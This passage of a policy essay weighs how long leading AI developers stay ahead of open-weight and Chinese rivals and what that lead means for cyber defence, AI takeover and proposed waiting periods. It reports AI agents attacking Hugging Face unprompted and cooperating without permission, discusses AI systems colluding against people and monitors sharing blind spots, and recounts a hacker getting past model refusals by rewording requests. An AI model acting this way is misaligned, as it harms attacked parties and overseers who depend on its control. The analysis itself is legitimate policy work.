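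Getting every owner to install a fix takes longer. Microsoft fixed the flaw behind WannaCry 59 days before the attack began in May 2017, yet the attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Some hospital and factory equipment no longer receives updates, so its owners have to isolate or replace it.

Eight months is also far too short to replace a whole country's encryption. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has given organisations until 2035 to finish moving to quantum-resistant encryption. According to VandeHei and Allen, Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. If it had been practical, a lead of several months would have been only enough time to start replacing the affected encryption.

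Biological defences can be slow too. The first Covid-19 vaccine to be authorised in a Western country after large trials took almost eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence, which was exceptionally fast. AISI warns that its hacking results do not show how far open-weight models lag in other abilities, so defenders against biological attacks can't assume they have four to seven months to prepare.

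Defenders cannot catch up during a steady lag if repairs take longer than the lag. Suppose each new generation of models exposes flaws that take ten months to fix, and open-weight models follow after six. Attackers who use open-weight models then have four months to exploit each set of flaws. AI that writes and tests repairs could shorten the repair time, which would help as much as lengthening the lag by the same amount.

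Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls keeping dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle". He describes a hacker in Ethiopia who used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to attack at least 14 companies. The hacker claimed to have permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and the hacker got around these by rewording his requests.

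The case shows that attackers may not have to wait for open weights. But it involved models that anybody could buy, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview much more tightly. Uren wants governments to concentrate on strengthening computer security instead. That work takes time, so restrictions that delay attackers by even a few months would support his policy.

### Whether rivals would protect people

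If several developers have comparable AI, anyone who tries to seize power with one system has to overcome the others. Those other systems could detect attacks, repair damaged networks and warn governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects AI to be among the best defences against other AI that people build carelessly or use maliciously.

A defender four months behind may be able to compensate with more chips, more staff and control of its own machines, but one several years behind probably could not. The short lags of 2026 therefore make a takeover by a single developer or AI system less likely.

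Having rival developers gives much less protection if their systems share the same faults. Suppose three AI systems monitor for dangerous behaviour and each misses it 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it in 0.1% of cases. If half of each system's misses come from a fault that all three share, they all miss it in about 5% of cases.

Models from different developers are likely to share some faults, because developers use similar methods, train on much of the same text and sometimes train on one another's outputs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of tests. Choosing at random among three wrong answers would produce a match 33% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even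 when different companies had built them.

Wrong exam answers are only indirect evidence about dangerous behaviour, but the incidents of 2026 are more direct evidence. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

Rival AI systems could also cooperate against people. If two systems were equally likely to win a fight that would destroy a fifth of what they both want, each could expect 40% of the total from fighting and 50% from an even, peaceful split. People would benefit from that bargain only if the systems needed something from them or had been successfully trained to protect them.

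The Hugging Face agents cooperated without permission, and according to Amodei some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. But they all came from one company, so the attack is weak evidence that systems from competing companies would do the same. Developers can also make such cooperation risky for the systems, for example by limiting communication between them and rewarding a system that reports another.

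People could lose control even if no AI system tried to take it. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario in which companies automate their management one after another, because any that refuse lose business to those that have automated. The automated companies trade mainly with each other, too fast for people to follow, and eventually use up resources that people need to survive, such as drinking water and farmland.

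*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument to governments and culture. States now depend on people to work, pay taxes and serve in armies, which gives governments a reason to look after them. If AI did most of the work and produced most of the tax revenue, governments would have less reason to look after people. Citizens might still vote but find it harder to make governments act on their votes, especially if AI companies used their growing wealth to influence the rules.

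Near-equal rivals protect against a single developer that seeks to rule, but they could also speed up the gradual displacement of people by AI. Within one country, people might prevent this displacement, because they would still own the companies and could use AI advisers to notice the danger and change the law in time. But a country that slowed automation could lose business and military strength to one that did not, and this pressure is greater when the countries are nearly equal. Where countries compete, preventing displacement would take rules that bind all the competitors.

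### How both sides of the pacing debate use the gap

In June 2026 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March, put the American lead over China at six to nine months. He warned that the US could lose it through too much regulation, according to *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). The title of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sums up a common form of the argument.

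The estimates that reach the public debate can be much lower than the careful ones. After new releases from Moonshot and Alibaba in July, Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. Epoch AI's scores put Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, more than four months behind. (Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, which published Chow's article.)

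Supporters of a slower pace argue that the United States can slow down because it is ahead. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Amodei's view that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that Congress can restrain China further with tighter chip controls. The size of that advantage depends on what one measures. In *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, Anthropic bases its optimism largely on computing power, where the American lead is far larger than in models.

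Lifland agrees that the United States is ahead but thinks its lead is far too short. He expects that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and that this would probably require a deal with China. He would pause AI research now to gain time for negotiations. His disagreement with Amodei is mainly about how long safety work will take, so a more accurate measurement of the lead would not settle it.

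Bauschard (2026) questions the race itself in *The Race to What?*, asking what a lead in models is worth when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.

Amodei's November 2026 proposal includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model with significantly greater abilities could help improve later ones. A government agency could extend the wait. He wants to prevent a loop in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement or understanding. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

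The wait would not delay a company by its full length for every model, because researchers could keep using older ones. But the delays could add up over several generations. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day rule would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five. Those are uncertain medians, and they generously assume that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The table compares these delays with the measured lags:

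| Delay | Share of a four-month lead | Share of an eight-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| One wait of 60 days | 49% | 25% |
| One wait of 90 days | 74% | 37% |
| 2 months (AI research) | 50% | 25% |
| 3½ to 5 months (office work) | 88–125% | 44–63% |

The shares are probably too high because they assume that followers would not slow down, but a slower leader would give them less to copy. In the earlier equation for a steady gap, (a − b) / k, suppose the leader's own progress falls from 14 points a year to 12, while the follower's stays at 6 and k stays at 1. The gap shrinks from 8 points to 6 and stays there. The lag falls only from about seven months to six, because the leader now takes longer to gain each point.

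If a company sells its new model during a waiting period, a foreign developer not subject to the law could use it for AI research before the company is allowed to. Even if the company barred foreign users, resellers could give them access, as they have with Claude.

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out smaller ones. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argued that big developers can afford the fixed costs, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. The waiting period covers only frontier models, so most makers of small models would never face it. His objection is stronger for a new company trying to reach the frontier, which would have to pay for tests and audits before it had much income.

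In September he had told the companies that they were free to slow down by themselves. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he opposed an exemption from competition law "so you can form a cartel", and preferred product liability to an approval process. This is hard to reconcile with his June warning, since a voluntary slowdown reduces the country's lead as much as a compulsory one of the same length. He could reply that companies can end a voluntary slowdown at once if China catches up, while a law takes time to change. But without an agreement, each company still risks falling behind the other if it slows down first.

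How large a 60-day wait looks relative to a developer's lead also depends on which tests one trusts. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about two months behind on DeepSeek's tests and about eight months behind on CAISI's, so the wait equals either the whole lead or a quarter of it. For a rule about AI that builds AI, the most relevant lag would be in the ability to do AI research, but that lag has not been measured.
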